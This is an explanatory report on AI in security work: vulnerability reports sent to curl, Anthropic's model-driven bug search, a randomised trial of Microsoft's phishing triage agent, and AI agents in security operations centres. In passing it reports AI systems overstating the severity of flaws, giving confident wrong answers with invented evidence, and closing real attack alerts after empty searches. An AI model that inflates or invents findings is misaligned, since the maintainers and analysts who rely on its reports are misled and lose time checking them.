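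In July, curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. No emergency followed, and they came back rested, although Stenberg couldn't rule out that attackers had benefited. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, compared with the nine curl published in all of 2025.

### The reviewer's load

Suppose a team receives 100 reports, spends an hour checking each one, and takes eight hours to fix and announce each real flaw. The checking time per real flaw is the time per report divided by the share of reports that are valid.

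| Share valid | Real flaws | Checking hours per real flaw | Hours spent fixing | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 20 | 40 | 140 |
| 50% | 50 | 2 | 400 | 500 |
| 90% | 90 | 1.1 | 720 | 820 |

Better reports greatly reduce the checking time per real flaw, but the team's total work grows almost sixfold because it has 90 flaws to fix instead of five. Nearly all of the reduction in checking time per flaw comes from raising the share of valid reports from 5% to 50%. After that, better filtering hardly helps, and the team needs faster repairs. If AI halved the repair time when 90% of reports are valid, the total would fall from 820 hours to 460.

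The curl figures follow this pattern. In the first half of 2025, the team received two reports a week and 5% were valid, which is about one real vulnerability every ten weeks. It now receives seven a week and 15% are valid, which is about one every week. The team reads about seven reports per vulnerability, down from 20, but has ten times as many vulnerabilities to fix. It also gets about three ordinary bugs a week from the same reports.

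The example assumes that a false report takes as long to check as a real one. A well-written false report probably takes longer to check than obvious nonsense, and Stenberg complains that AI reports are now hundreds of lines long and repetitive.

### Anthropic's search and the experts who check it

Anthropic has been searching open-source software with Claude Mythos Preview and other models, and pays experts to check the results before maintainers see them. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to test the guess. If the test succeeds, it writes a report with steps to reproduce the fault. According to Carlini and colleagues, a second copy of the model then filters out trivial findings. Six outside security firms reproduce the remaining faults, judge how serious they are and write to the maintainers.

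The public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives these counts for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a fix | 629 |

About 12% of the reported flaws have a known fix, and 4,458 do not. Only 1,862 of the reports had gone through the firms first. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, sometimes because they had asked for unchecked findings. It warns that some of these reports may be false.

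The 94.2% rate uses a generous definition of "real", which includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). The firms also review the findings that look most serious first, so the rate may not hold for the 31,590 they haven't reviewed.

Curl's experience with a related Anthropic scanning service shows how much the share of valid reports depends on whether ordinary bugs count. In November the service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, and the curl team published its verdict on them. It agreed that 41 pointed to a real problem, which is 91% and close to the firms' figure, but it accepted only five, or 11%, as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one was completely wrong. Curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a minor vulnerability, which accounts for some of the gap.

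Experts and maintainers also disagree with the model about severity. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in May, reported less favorable results from a larger sample. Experts had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be both real and high or critical.

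Maintainers are stricter still. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at the findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells help with deciding which flaws matter, but the ratings come from Anthropic's own records. Some of this gap is expected, though maintainers still have to correct the ratings. Anthropic first reports the findings that look worst, and when nearly all the ratings are near the top of the scale, most corrections will be downward.

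Having experts check AI findings before they reach maintainers prevents a lot of false reports, but it's slow. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, so some of the checking was wasted.

### Which parts of the checking AI can take over

AI has largely taken over the work of reproducing flaws. A good report needs a small program that triggers the flaw, and writing one used to be among the hardest parts of a researcher's work. Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two. Curl's maintainers can run the program to see the flaw themselves, and later turn the program into a permanent test.

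However, reproducing a fault doesn't prove that the software's behaviour is wrong. When someone scanned curl with Mythos in May 2026, the model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team spent several hours reviewing them and accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour already mentioned in curl's documentation, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

Judging severity requires knowing how people use the software. Stenberg describes AI reports of flaws that depend on combinations of options nobody is likely to use, or that cause failures any developer would notice at once. The model can prove that such a combination fails, but the maintainers have to decide whether the failure could hurt anyone. They can often make a rough judgement quickly, and over the last few years they could see almost immediately that more than 90% of submissions were below high severity.

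Some reports identify serious flaws. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's scanner to find the first flaw since 2023 that the curl team rated high severity. The team confirmed it within hours, then had to weigh the risk that a rushed release could introduce new faults against leaving users exposed for longer. It brought the next release forward by two weeks, warned software distributors and paying customers in advance, and kept the details private until the fix was out.

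The curl project can't handle every flaw that carefully. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more people can help assess and fix them. Attackers also see these flaws earlier, but Stenberg accepts this so that the project can keep up.

Writing the fix is only partly automated. Many of the 45 reports in November came with a suggested patch. A few of these patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work out the fix. The report that was completely wrong had the issue backwards, and anyone who approved its patch without understanding the code would have introduced the vulnerability the report described into curl.

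AI does help review changes to curl's code. Stenberg considers human reviewers much better overall, but says AI tools often find another problem or two after the humans have no more objections. Since the two catch different mistakes, curl uses both.

Money may raise the limit somewhat. TNW (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was putting $35 million of credits into open-source security, including work on automating patches. In a scan announced at the same time, a person must still approve every patch. Companies that pay their own staff are also struggling to keep up. HackerOne (2026) says average repair times for critical flaws fell by 61% in two years, but the number of valid reports still open rose by 131%.

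Flaws get fixed faster when the people who check them also control the code. Anthropic says business customers used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It says this was quicker largely because they were repairing their own software. In open source, serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

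## Phishing triage: a randomised trial with 167 analysts

Many companies ask employees to report phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. Like curl's maintainers, their security teams have to check reports that are mostly false alarms. In the launch post for its Phishing Triage Agent, Microsoft says at least nine in ten reported emails are harmless bulk mail or spam, and checking one can take up to 30 minutes. The agent follows the auto-close design, closing the emails it judges harmless and leaving the rest to analysts.

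*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes the first randomised trial of its kind, in which James Bono of Microsoft tested this agent with professional analysts. The trial measured how much faster analysts worked with the agent and how often they accepted its mistakes.

### How the trial worked

Bono started with 93 randomly chosen emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders and security researchers judged 11 to be malicious and 82 not. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono planted mistakes for the analysts to catch or miss. Ten malicious emails were falsely labelled "not malicious" and five harmless ones "malicious". For example, a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 came with the explanation the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

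Each analyst judged 25 emails:

| Agent's verdict | Malicious emails | Harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious" | 4 | 1 |
| "Not malicious" | 1 | 19 |

The agent therefore had a precision and a recall of 80%, close to what Microsoft had measured internally on large samples.

Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

- 52 worked without AI, with the emails in random order.
- 56 got the five flagged emails first and saw the agent's verdicts and reasons. Bono told them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.
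- 59 got the same order but didn't know that an AI had produced it, and saw no verdicts or reasons.

Every analyst had the text and attachments of each email, and screenshots of the email and the pages its links opened. Analysts who made an honest effort earned $35 to $85, depending on their speed and accuracy. They scored four points for catching a malicious email and one point for clearing a harmless email.

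### Calculating the effect of auto-close

Bono calls the auto-close design "resolve-benign". At least one developer besides Microsoft has also tried it. *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, a system that imitates analysts' actions to close harmless alerts and pass on critical ones.

Bono calculated the auto-close results after the trial, because no analyst had worked under auto-close. The analysts who saw the agent's verdicts had judged all 25 emails. The calculation keeps each analyst's answers on the five flagged emails and uses the agent's verdicts for the other 20. If an analyst caught the malicious email that the agent had called harmless, it still counts as missed, because under auto-close the analyst would never have seen it.

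This method shows both what auto-close would achieve and what analysts catch when they see every email. But it assumes that analysts would treat flagged emails the same way if they saw no others. After months of working through a queue in which four out of five emails are malicious, analysts might confirm the flags with less thought.

Bono's main measure is the number of real threats an analyst finds per minute:

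without AI = share of emails that are malicious × share of threats caught ÷ average minutes per email

with auto-close = agent's precision × share of its correct flags confirmed ÷ average minutes per flagged email

Without AI, analysts spent an average of 1.9 minutes on a malicious email and 2.4 on a harmless one. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they match its totals only if they are minutes.) At this pace, if 12% of emails are malicious, an analyst would find a threat about every 25 minutes.

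The second formula leaves out the agent's recall. An agent that flagged one obvious phishing email and closed everything else would score very well on this measure, so the speed figures mean little without the number of threats missed.

### What the analysts gained

With auto-close, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute, or about one every four minutes. The gain depends on how accurate the agent is and how many of the emails are malicious:

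| | 12% malicious | 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Agent makes no mistakes | 6.5 times | 4.0 times |
| Agent has 80% precision and recall | 5.0 times | 3.1 times |

Bono calls the bottom-right case pessimistic. The 6.5 figure is optimistic because it is calculated for an agent that makes no mistakes. The agent made none on the original 93 emails, but only 11 of those were malicious, and an agent that catches 76% of malicious emails on average would still catch all 11 about one time in 20. The best single estimate is probably 5.0, which combines Microsoft's internal accuracy figures with the share of malicious emails in the original sample.

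Most of the gain comes from the shorter queue. Bono applied the same auto-close calculation to the analysts who didn't know about the agent, and found that filtering out the "harmless" emails accounted for about 83% of the improvement in both the 6.5 and the 3.1 case. The agent's verdicts and explanations accounted for the other 17%.

The paper also reports a 77% improvement in accuracy. This refers to the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

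F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score rose from 0.53 without AI to 0.77 with the 80% agent and 0.93 with a perfect agent. Nearly all of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Analysts without AI called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious and averaged only 42% precision.

Average recall was 70% under auto-close with the 80% agent, compared with 79% without AI. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimates a drop of four points, which is not statistically significant, and concludes that productivity improved without reducing protection. That conclusion is too strong, because one of Bono's research questions was whether recall would stay within about three points of the manual result, and the estimated drop is larger than that. The trial was also too small to rule out an even larger one.

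Bono doesn't compare the analysts with the agent alone, but because the agent's errors were planted, its F1 score is known to be 0.80, slightly above the 0.77 for analysts using it. The gap is clearer across all 25 emails. The agent's verdicts were right on 23, while the group averages imply that analysts who saw the verdicts got about 21 right and analysts without AI about 17. The agent augmented the analysts' work, but there was no synergy, since analysts using the agent did worse than the agent alone.

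Microsoft's marketing overstates the results. In *Security Copilot in Defender*, cristinadagamah (March 2026) wrote that the agent "identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone", but left out "per minute". Without that qualifier, the claim can't be right, because analysts working alone found 79% of the threats, so even a perfect system could find only about 1.3 times as many. Another post from Microsoft (2026) attributes the results to "independent" studies, although a Microsoft employee wrote the paper about a Microsoft product.

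### When the agent calls a phishing email harmless

The trial found clear evidence of automation bias. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw that verdict also missed it. Without AI, 17% of analysts missed the same kind of email. Each analyst saw one such email, so these percentages represent roughly 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52.

The agent's false alarms had less effect. Analysts who saw the verdict accepted 54% of them, while analysts without AI called 48% of the same kind of email malicious. The difference is not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. But each analyst saw only one false alarm, so the estimate is imprecise. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 6-point increase runs from a 13-point decrease to a 25-point increase.

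Bono also points out that analysts with the agent spent 53% more time on each malicious email, which suggests they were investigating properly. But they saw most of those emails first, while they were still getting used to the task, and the analysts without AI saw theirs in random order. Order may also have affected the 46% figure, since the missed threat always came after the five flagged emails. The group that got the ordering without the verdicts could have settled both questions, but Bono left it out of the tables on time and errors.

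Seeing "not malicious" seems to have made analysts less suspicious in general, rather than much worse at telling threats from ordinary mail. They caught fewer of the threats the agent had missed, but they also called only 14% of the correctly cleared emails malicious, down from 35% without AI. A standard measure called d′ separates these two effects:

d′ = z(share of threats caught) − z(share of harmless emails called malicious)

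Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, and a d′ of zero means guessing. On the emails the agent called harmless, d′ is about 1.3 without AI and 1.2 with it, so analysts' ability to tell the emails apart barely changed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) similarly found, in an experiment with car listings, that more detailed AI advice made people follow it more often but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

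Trusting the agent was also a sensible strategy in this trial. Someone who copied every verdict would have scored 35 of 40 points, compared with an average of about 33 for the analysts who saw the verdicts and 29 for those without AI. Copying would have been much faster, and the pay scheme rewarded speed. A company that measures analysts by how many cases they close creates a similar incentive.

### A thousand reported emails

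Suppose a company receives 1,000 reported emails, of which 118 are malicious, about the same share as in Bono's original sample. The agent has 80% precision and recall, so it flags 118 emails. About 94 of these are real threats and 24 are false alarms. It closes the other 882, including 24 real threats.

Under auto-close, analysts confirm 83 of the 94 threats (88%) and accept 13 of the 24 false alarms (54%). If they also review the 882 closed emails with the verdicts visible, they catch another 13 of the 24 missed threats (54%), but wrongly call 120 of the 858 harmless emails malicious (14%), which adds 120 more false alarms.

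| | Threats found | Threats missed | False alarms | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 94 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Auto-close, analysts check the flagged emails | 83 | 35 | 13 | 5 |
| Analysts review everything and see the verdicts | 96 | 22 | 133 | 32 |
| Analysts review everything without AI | 97 | 21 | 312 | 39 |

These totals are calculated from the trial's group averages, not measured in the trial, and small differences between rows mean little. For example, if we used the 79% recall that Bono reports, analysts without AI would find 93 threats instead of 97.

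The agent finds more threats alone than with analysts checking its flags. Under auto-close, the analysts can only remove flags, and here they remove 11 correct flags along with 11 false alarms.

### Is it worth reviewing the "harmless" emails?

In the example, people who review the emails the agent has called harmless catch 13 of the 24 threats it missed, which raises recall from 70% to 81%. This is a substantial improvement, although Bono argues that people gain little from reviewing these emails because they tend to agree with the agent.

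The better argument for auto-close is the time it saves. Reviewing the 882 emails takes about 27 hours. That is roughly two hours for each extra threat found, compared with about four minutes per threat in the flagged queue. The review also produces nine false alarms for every extra threat. Two hours may still be worth spending to prevent a password theft, but many phishing emails would have done no damage.

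Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give a rule for deciding which alerts a person should see:

pass the alert on if its probability of being malicious ≥ cost of a needless check ÷ (cost of a needless check + cost of a missed attack)

They assume that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a needless check, so a person should see any alert with at least a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of being malicious. In the example, an email the agent calls harmless has only a 2.7% chance of being malicious, so the rule favours closing it. But if a missed attack is worse than about 36 needless checks, the rule favours passing these emails on. At two or three minutes each, 36 checks take less than two hours of an analyst's time, and a company that takes phishing seriously could easily consider a missed attack worse than that.

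The company could also make the agent more cautious, so that it passes on every doubtful email. *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026) tested four phishing detectors that caught 92% to 98% of phishing emails, with a precision of 65% to 71%. The best detector's results imply that about half of the test emails were phishing. If only 118 of 1,000 emails were phishing, its precision would fall to about 26%. It would flag around 450 of the 1,000 emails and miss only two or three threats.

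If analysts confirmed 88% of the real threats, as in Bono's trial, they would find about 102 in roughly 15 hours. Reviewing all 1,000 emails with the 80% agent's verdicts finds 96 in 32 hours. The comparison is rough because the detectors and emails differ, but it suggests that using a more cautious filter makes better use of analysts' time than having them reread everything a less cautious one has closed.

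Microsoft says in its launch post that its agent typically clears over 95% of submissions. If 118 of 1,000 reported emails were threats, an agent that cleared over 95% would leave fewer than 50 emails for analysts, so it would have to close at least 68 of the threats. A buyer should therefore find out what share of its reported emails are malicious before treating a very short queue as good news.

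Closing an alert is also different from finishing an investigation, as Antipov (2026) points out in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, a Russian article on AI investigators. One alert can be a false alarm while related events still need attention. If some logs never arrived, the agent's failure to find signs of an attack isn't evidence that there was none.

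### When a person should overrule a "malicious" verdict

In the example, analysts dismiss 22 of the agent's 118 flags. About half of the dismissed emails are real threats, a much higher share than among all reported emails. Under Chowdhury and Tanvir's rule, someone else should check the dismissed emails.

Whether overruling helps on balance depends on the agent's precision and the cost of each kind of mistake. It pays when:

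(1 − precision) × share of false alarms dismissed × cost of a false alarm > precision × share of real threats dismissed × cost of a missed threat

With the trial's figures, the left side is 0.2 × 0.46 = 0.092 times the harm of a false alarm, and the right side is 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.096 times the harm of a missed threat. Overruling is therefore worthwhile only if a false alarm does at least slightly more harm than a missed threat. The trial's scoring gave more weight to missed threats, with four points for catching a threat and one for clearing a harmless email.

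Analysts have less reason to overrule a more accurate agent. If precision and recall rose to 95% and the analysts behaved the same way, they would remove three false alarms but also about 13 real threats. At 50% precision, overruling would be worthwhile as long as a missed threat was less than about four times as harmful as a false alarm.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the company does after a "malicious" verdict. Quarantining an email disrupts little and is easy to undo, so the agent's verdict could stand until a second analyst agrees to release the email. Locking an employee's account or blocking a major customer's address can stop people from working, so a person should be able to prevent that quickly. The email could stay in quarantine while the analyst investigates.

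Analysts inside a company may also be better at overruling the agent than those in the trial, who were outsiders judging Microsoft employees' mail and couldn't ask a colleague whether an odd invoice was expected. An analyst who has checked with the supplier has much better grounds for releasing an email than one who only finds the agent's explanation unconvincing. It would therefore make sense to ask analysts for evidence the agent didn't have before they release a flagged email.

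### Checking closed emails without seeing the verdict

A team using auto-close needs a way to find what the agent misses. Having analysts review its closed cases works poorly if they can see its verdicts, because in the trial they missed almost half of its errors when they could. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) report a related problem from a field study at a university. The analysts had seen the AI's reasoning, so they could not judge its work independently. The researchers suggest having outsiders redo some of the tickets.

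In a blind audit, analysts would review a random sample of closed emails without seeing the AI's verdict. A sample of 300 emails from the example should contain about eight missed threats. At the trial's rates, analysts without AI would catch nearly seven of them, while analysts who saw the verdicts would catch about four.

The blind analysts would also call about 100 harmless emails malicious, so the company can't treat their answers as correct. More experienced people would need to decide which of the flagged emails are malicious, much as Bono used expert graders to classify the original 93. That's a lot of work for seven threats, but an audit is mainly meant to estimate how many threats the agent misses.

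The sample has to be fairly large. If experts check 100 closed emails and find no threats, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, above the 2.7% in the example. Finding none in 300 would put the rate below about 1%, or fewer than nine missed threats among the 882 closed emails.

According to Microsoft's product documentation, the agent tags each incident it handles and attaches an explanation of its verdict, so an auditor who opens a closed case in the normal way will see the verdict. Hiding it requires giving the auditor a separate copy of the email and its evidence. Even then, an auditor who knows that every email in the batch comes from closed cases effectively knows the verdict.

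One solution is to mix a few closed emails into the normal queue and hide the agent's verdict on every email in the queue until the analyst has decided. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier research and notes that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. The trial suggests that hiding the verdicts would sacrifice little of the productivity gain, since at least 78% of it came from the shorter queue in every scenario. Analysts could see the agent's reasons after deciding, and any disagreement could go to a colleague.

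Audits would also help the agent learn. According to Microsoft's documentation, analysts can correct a verdict and save the correction as a lesson for similar emails. Under auto-close they see mostly flagged emails, so most of their corrections will teach the agent to be less suspicious. The agent will seldom be corrected on a threat it missed unless someone checks for missed threats.

Another AI system could provide some of the second look. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built a system that challenges each proposed verdict on a security alert. A separate AI judge then weighs the verdict and the challenge against the evidence, and triggers another round if evidence is missing. The full system missed 3.1% of attacks and passed 18.4% of alerts to analysts. This could greatly reduce the number of wrongly closed cases, although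 two AI systems may miss the same problems when a person would catch them.

### How far the results carry over

Bono's planted errors probably differ from the agent's real ones. The agent had correctly identified the malicious emails before Bono changed the verdicts. The emails it misses in practice may look more innocent, and people may miss more of them too. If so, reviewing closed emails would find fewer threats than the example suggests. The false explanations were also generic. An explanation of a real mistake might contain an error that an alert analyst would notice, or it might fit the email better and be more persuasive.

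The analysts were also using the agent for the first time, for less than an hour on average. With experience they might learn which kinds of email it gets wrong, or come to trust it more after a long run of correct verdicts. The trial can't show which is more likely. Bono told them how accurate the agent was, which real users may not know.

Bono excluded 13 responses that scored below 40%, which is worse than guessing. Four came from the group without AI, three from the group with the verdicts and six from the group with only the ordering. Bono reports that the exclusions did not affect the overall conclusions. Microsoft's involvement is a bigger reason for caution, because the company had an interest in a good result and Bono emphasised the 6.5 figure. But the paper also reports the 46% miss rate, which reflects poorly on the product.

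Nobody appears to have repeated the trial, either with a newer version of the agent or outside Microsoft. The company's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tested a different agent, which helps administrators set the rules for who can log in.

Microsoft now calls the phishing agent the Security Alert Triage Agent, and a preview version also handles alerts about password attacks, suspicious inbox rules and cloud systems. According to Microsoft's documentation, it closes the false alarms and leaves the rest open for an analyst, as it does with email. Analysts can't yet teach it by correcting its verdicts on these new alerts, and the phishing trial provides no estimate of how many real attacks among them the agent will close as false alarms.

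## Security operations centres: AI assistants and investigators at work

A reported phishing email contains most of the evidence an analyst needs to judge it. Most other SOC alerts are a few lines about something suspicious, so the analyst has to collect the evidence from several systems. AI agents can now do much of this collecting. They are less reliable at deciding what the evidence means, and most organisations still don't let them act on their conclusions without approval.

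### Following one alert

Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, worked as entry-level analysts in a university SOC and built an agent to help with the job. One alert concerned a computer on the network that was exchanging traffic with a server known for controlling malware. The agent handled it in six steps:

1. It searched the network logs for traffic between the two addresses.
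2. It looked up the server's domain on VirusTotal, where 17 of 95 security products flagged it.
3. It found the computer's internal address in a second set of logs.
4. It matched that address to a particular device.
5. It looked up the device's owner in the staff directory.
6. It wrote a report, which concluded that the computer was probably compromised and recommended isolating it and blocking the domain.

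None of these steps is difficult, but an analyst working by hand has to use five separate systems.

The researchers timed themselves on eight tickets, doing each one both by hand and with the agent, and report that the agent cut the time by about 40%. Whichever method came second had an advantage, because the researcher already knew the case. The agent cut the time by 56% when it came second and only 4% when it came first. Counting only first attempts, tickets took an average of about 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the agent, a saving of 37%. So the 40% looks about right, but it comes from very few tickets, timed by the people who built the agent.

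On another ticket, the agent wrongly recommended isolating a web server after an alert warned of a possible attack on the server's database. An analyst told it to look at the actual traffic. The traffic was a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its filename, and the word "reverse" had triggered the alert.

The evidence in that case was in the logs, and a better agent would have checked it without help, but analysts also rely on facts that aren't in any log. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the things they take into account: which systems the business depends on, what its users are like, which regulations apply, and the political situation in the country. A large transfer of files at midnight looks like theft unless the analyst knows that the finance department is changing suppliers that week.

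| Step | What AI can now do | What the logs may not show |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Flags unusual behaviour and looks for attacks that other tools missed | Which systems matter most to the business |
| Gathering evidence | Searches logs, checks addresses and identifies the device and its owner | Whom to ask about an odd event |
| Judging | Proposes a verdict with reasons, or closes the alert | Whether the activity was planned |
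| Containing | Isolates a computer or disables an account | What stops working as a result |

An organisation could write some of this down for an agent. But Albanese and colleagues point out that much of what analysts know is tacit, meaning they have never put it into words, and newcomers learn it by working alongside them.

AI is also taking on more of the detection. Security Point Break (2026) reports on a Microsoft agent that searches for attacks by itself. A typical investigation took 28 minutes and cost about $2 in model usage. Customers or experts graded 1,088 alerts from 120 days of use and judged 80.1% correct, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks the agent missed.

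### What analysts use AI for

The most detailed record of analysts using AI at work comes from eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems for attacks. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 queries that 45 eSentire analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024.

About 31% of the queries were about commands, often simply "what does this do?". Another 22% asked for help with writing, such as making an incident report clearer, and 11% were about code. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Among the 950 queries about commands, only 3% asked for one, and those came from seven analysts. The other analysts used the explanation and decided for themselves whether they were looking at an attack.

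Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations. That may be true, but the chatbot had no access to the internet or the SOC's systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data. Analysts who can't show a chatbot the surrounding logs have little reason to ask it for a verdict. The study covers an older chatbot that could only explain what analysts pasted into it, so it can't show how they would use an agent that gathers its own evidence.

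The analysts were also volunteers, and one of them sent about 600 of the queries. Use grew from fewer than ten queries a day to more than 30, which suggests that some analysts found the chatbot helpful. Singh and colleagues didn't measure whether its answers were correct or whether anyone worked faster.

*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses more recent opinions, from 892 posts on Reddit security forums between December 2022 and September 2025. Triage and incident response were the most popular topic. But people who said they already used AI mentioned it more often for scripts and searches (28% of their posts) and reports (26%), where an analyst can easily check the result, than for triage (18%).

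The posters liked AI's speed and distrusted its conclusions:

| Topic | Positive posts | Negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | 174 | 97 |
| Efficiency | 54 | 10 |
| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Security and privacy | 6 | 46 |
| Working without supervision | 6 | 41 |
| Cost | 5 | 30 |

Many posters trusted AI to explain confusing logs and remove obvious false alarms. One senior analyst said it had cut average triage time from about 45 minutes to under two. Most complaints were about confident wrong answers, including invented evidence, and the work of checking them. Another poster said their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the AI as dealing with incidents. Only five posts described handing a whole class of tasks to AI without human approval.

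Nath and colleagues couldn't verify who the posters were, and people who discuss AI on Reddit are probably more interested in it than most analysts. The opinions also predate the models of 2026, so complaints about invented evidence may be out of date. Caution still makes sense, because an analyst who has to recheck everything saves little time.

### A test of analysts with and without AI

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) describes an experiment in which 148 participants investigated simulated alerts, either by hand or with an AI investigation tool. Those with the tool finished 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate. Their investigations also stayed thorough as they grew tired.

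Dropzone AI made the tool and sells it as a way to automate this work, so it had an interest in the result. The experiment tested only one product, and other tools may do better or worse. It also used prepared cases, while a real SOC has messier data. The size of the effect is still believable, because the time saving is similar to the one in the university SOC and analysts in the phishing trial also became more accurate with AI.

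This is evidence of augmentation but not of synergy, because the experiment only compared analysts who had the tool with analysts who didn't.

### How much depends on the workflow

The same model can be useless or very accurate depending on how it gets its evidence. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), from the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, show this in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*. They invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with half an hour of web server logs, taken either from a quiet period or from an attack in which someone scanned the server, guessed passwords and tried to get in.

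In the simple version of the test, a model received the alert and a short summary of the logs, then gave a verdict. In the workflow version, the model first chose from a few prepared database searches, could add one of its own, and picked keywords to look for in the other logs. A second call to the model summarised the results, and a third either gave a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or requested one more round of searching. Each model did each test 100 times.

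| Model | Attack identified, simple version | Attack identified, workflow | Quiet period identified, simple version | Quiet period identified, workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 14% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 100% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 63% | 85% |

Performance on the attack improved from 0% to an average of about 93%, but the 0% makes the simple version look worse than it was. Eilertsen and colleagues write that the models wrongly called the attack benign, whereas their own results show that about two-thirds of the verdicts were "uncertain". A SOC that sends uncertain cases to an analyst could still have caught those.

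GPT-5-mini had the opposite problem. It identified the attack every time but called the quiet period "uncertain" every time. That would send every false alarm to a person, as Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* points out. Since most alerts are false alarms, the analysts would save very little time. The fix might be easy, because the model separated the two cases perfectly and only needed a lower bar for calling activity "benign".

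The main limitation is that the 100 runs reused the same logs instead of covering different cases. The experiment shows how consistently each model handled one attack and one quiet period, and that access to evidence matters a great deal. It doesn't measure how often these models would be right across a normal week's alerts.

Tsegai and colleagues ran a broader test on 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network, 225 of them related to an attack. They used the same model, GPT-4.1, in five common agent designs. Even the best design dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and more elaborate designs did worse. When one of the more elaborate designs reviewed its own verdicts, it corrected 16 mistakes but changed 79 correct verdicts to wrong ones. Another corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 132.

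The agents often treated an empty search as proof that nothing had happened. A design that searched step by step dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. An empty result may only mean the agent searched the wrong place or hour. Most designs also found less evidence before closing an alert than before passing one on, even though nobody checks a closed alert.

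The researchers' own design, which missed only 3.1% of attacks, uses a separate AI judge and requires stronger evidence before closing an alert. The judge corrected 31 wrong verdicts and did not overturn any correct ones. So a second AI opinion can help if it starts from the evidence rather than the first agent's reasoning.

However, the test was easier than it looks, because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones in the sample. A filter that passed on every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which beat all the AI systems. The agents had no past results to learn this from, but an analyst who had worked there for a month might have noticed it.

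Attacks were also far more common in the test by Tsegai and colleagues than in a real SOC. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) cite a large organisation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts came from real attacks, in their survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. The best design in the test wrongly passed on roughly 1.2% of harmless alerts. If only 0.01% of alerts came from attacks, that would mean more than 100 false alarms for every attack. Ndichu and colleagues also found that few studies of alert screening test their systems in working SOCs.

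### Closing alerts without approval

Some companies already let AI close most alerts. UnderDefense (2026), which runs security operations for other firms, says it automatically closes at least 95% of investigations as false positives. A person examines the rest and signs off on any response. Without an error rate, it's hard to know how safe this is. If one closure in 1,000 were wrong, a client with 10,000 investigations would miss nine or ten attacks.

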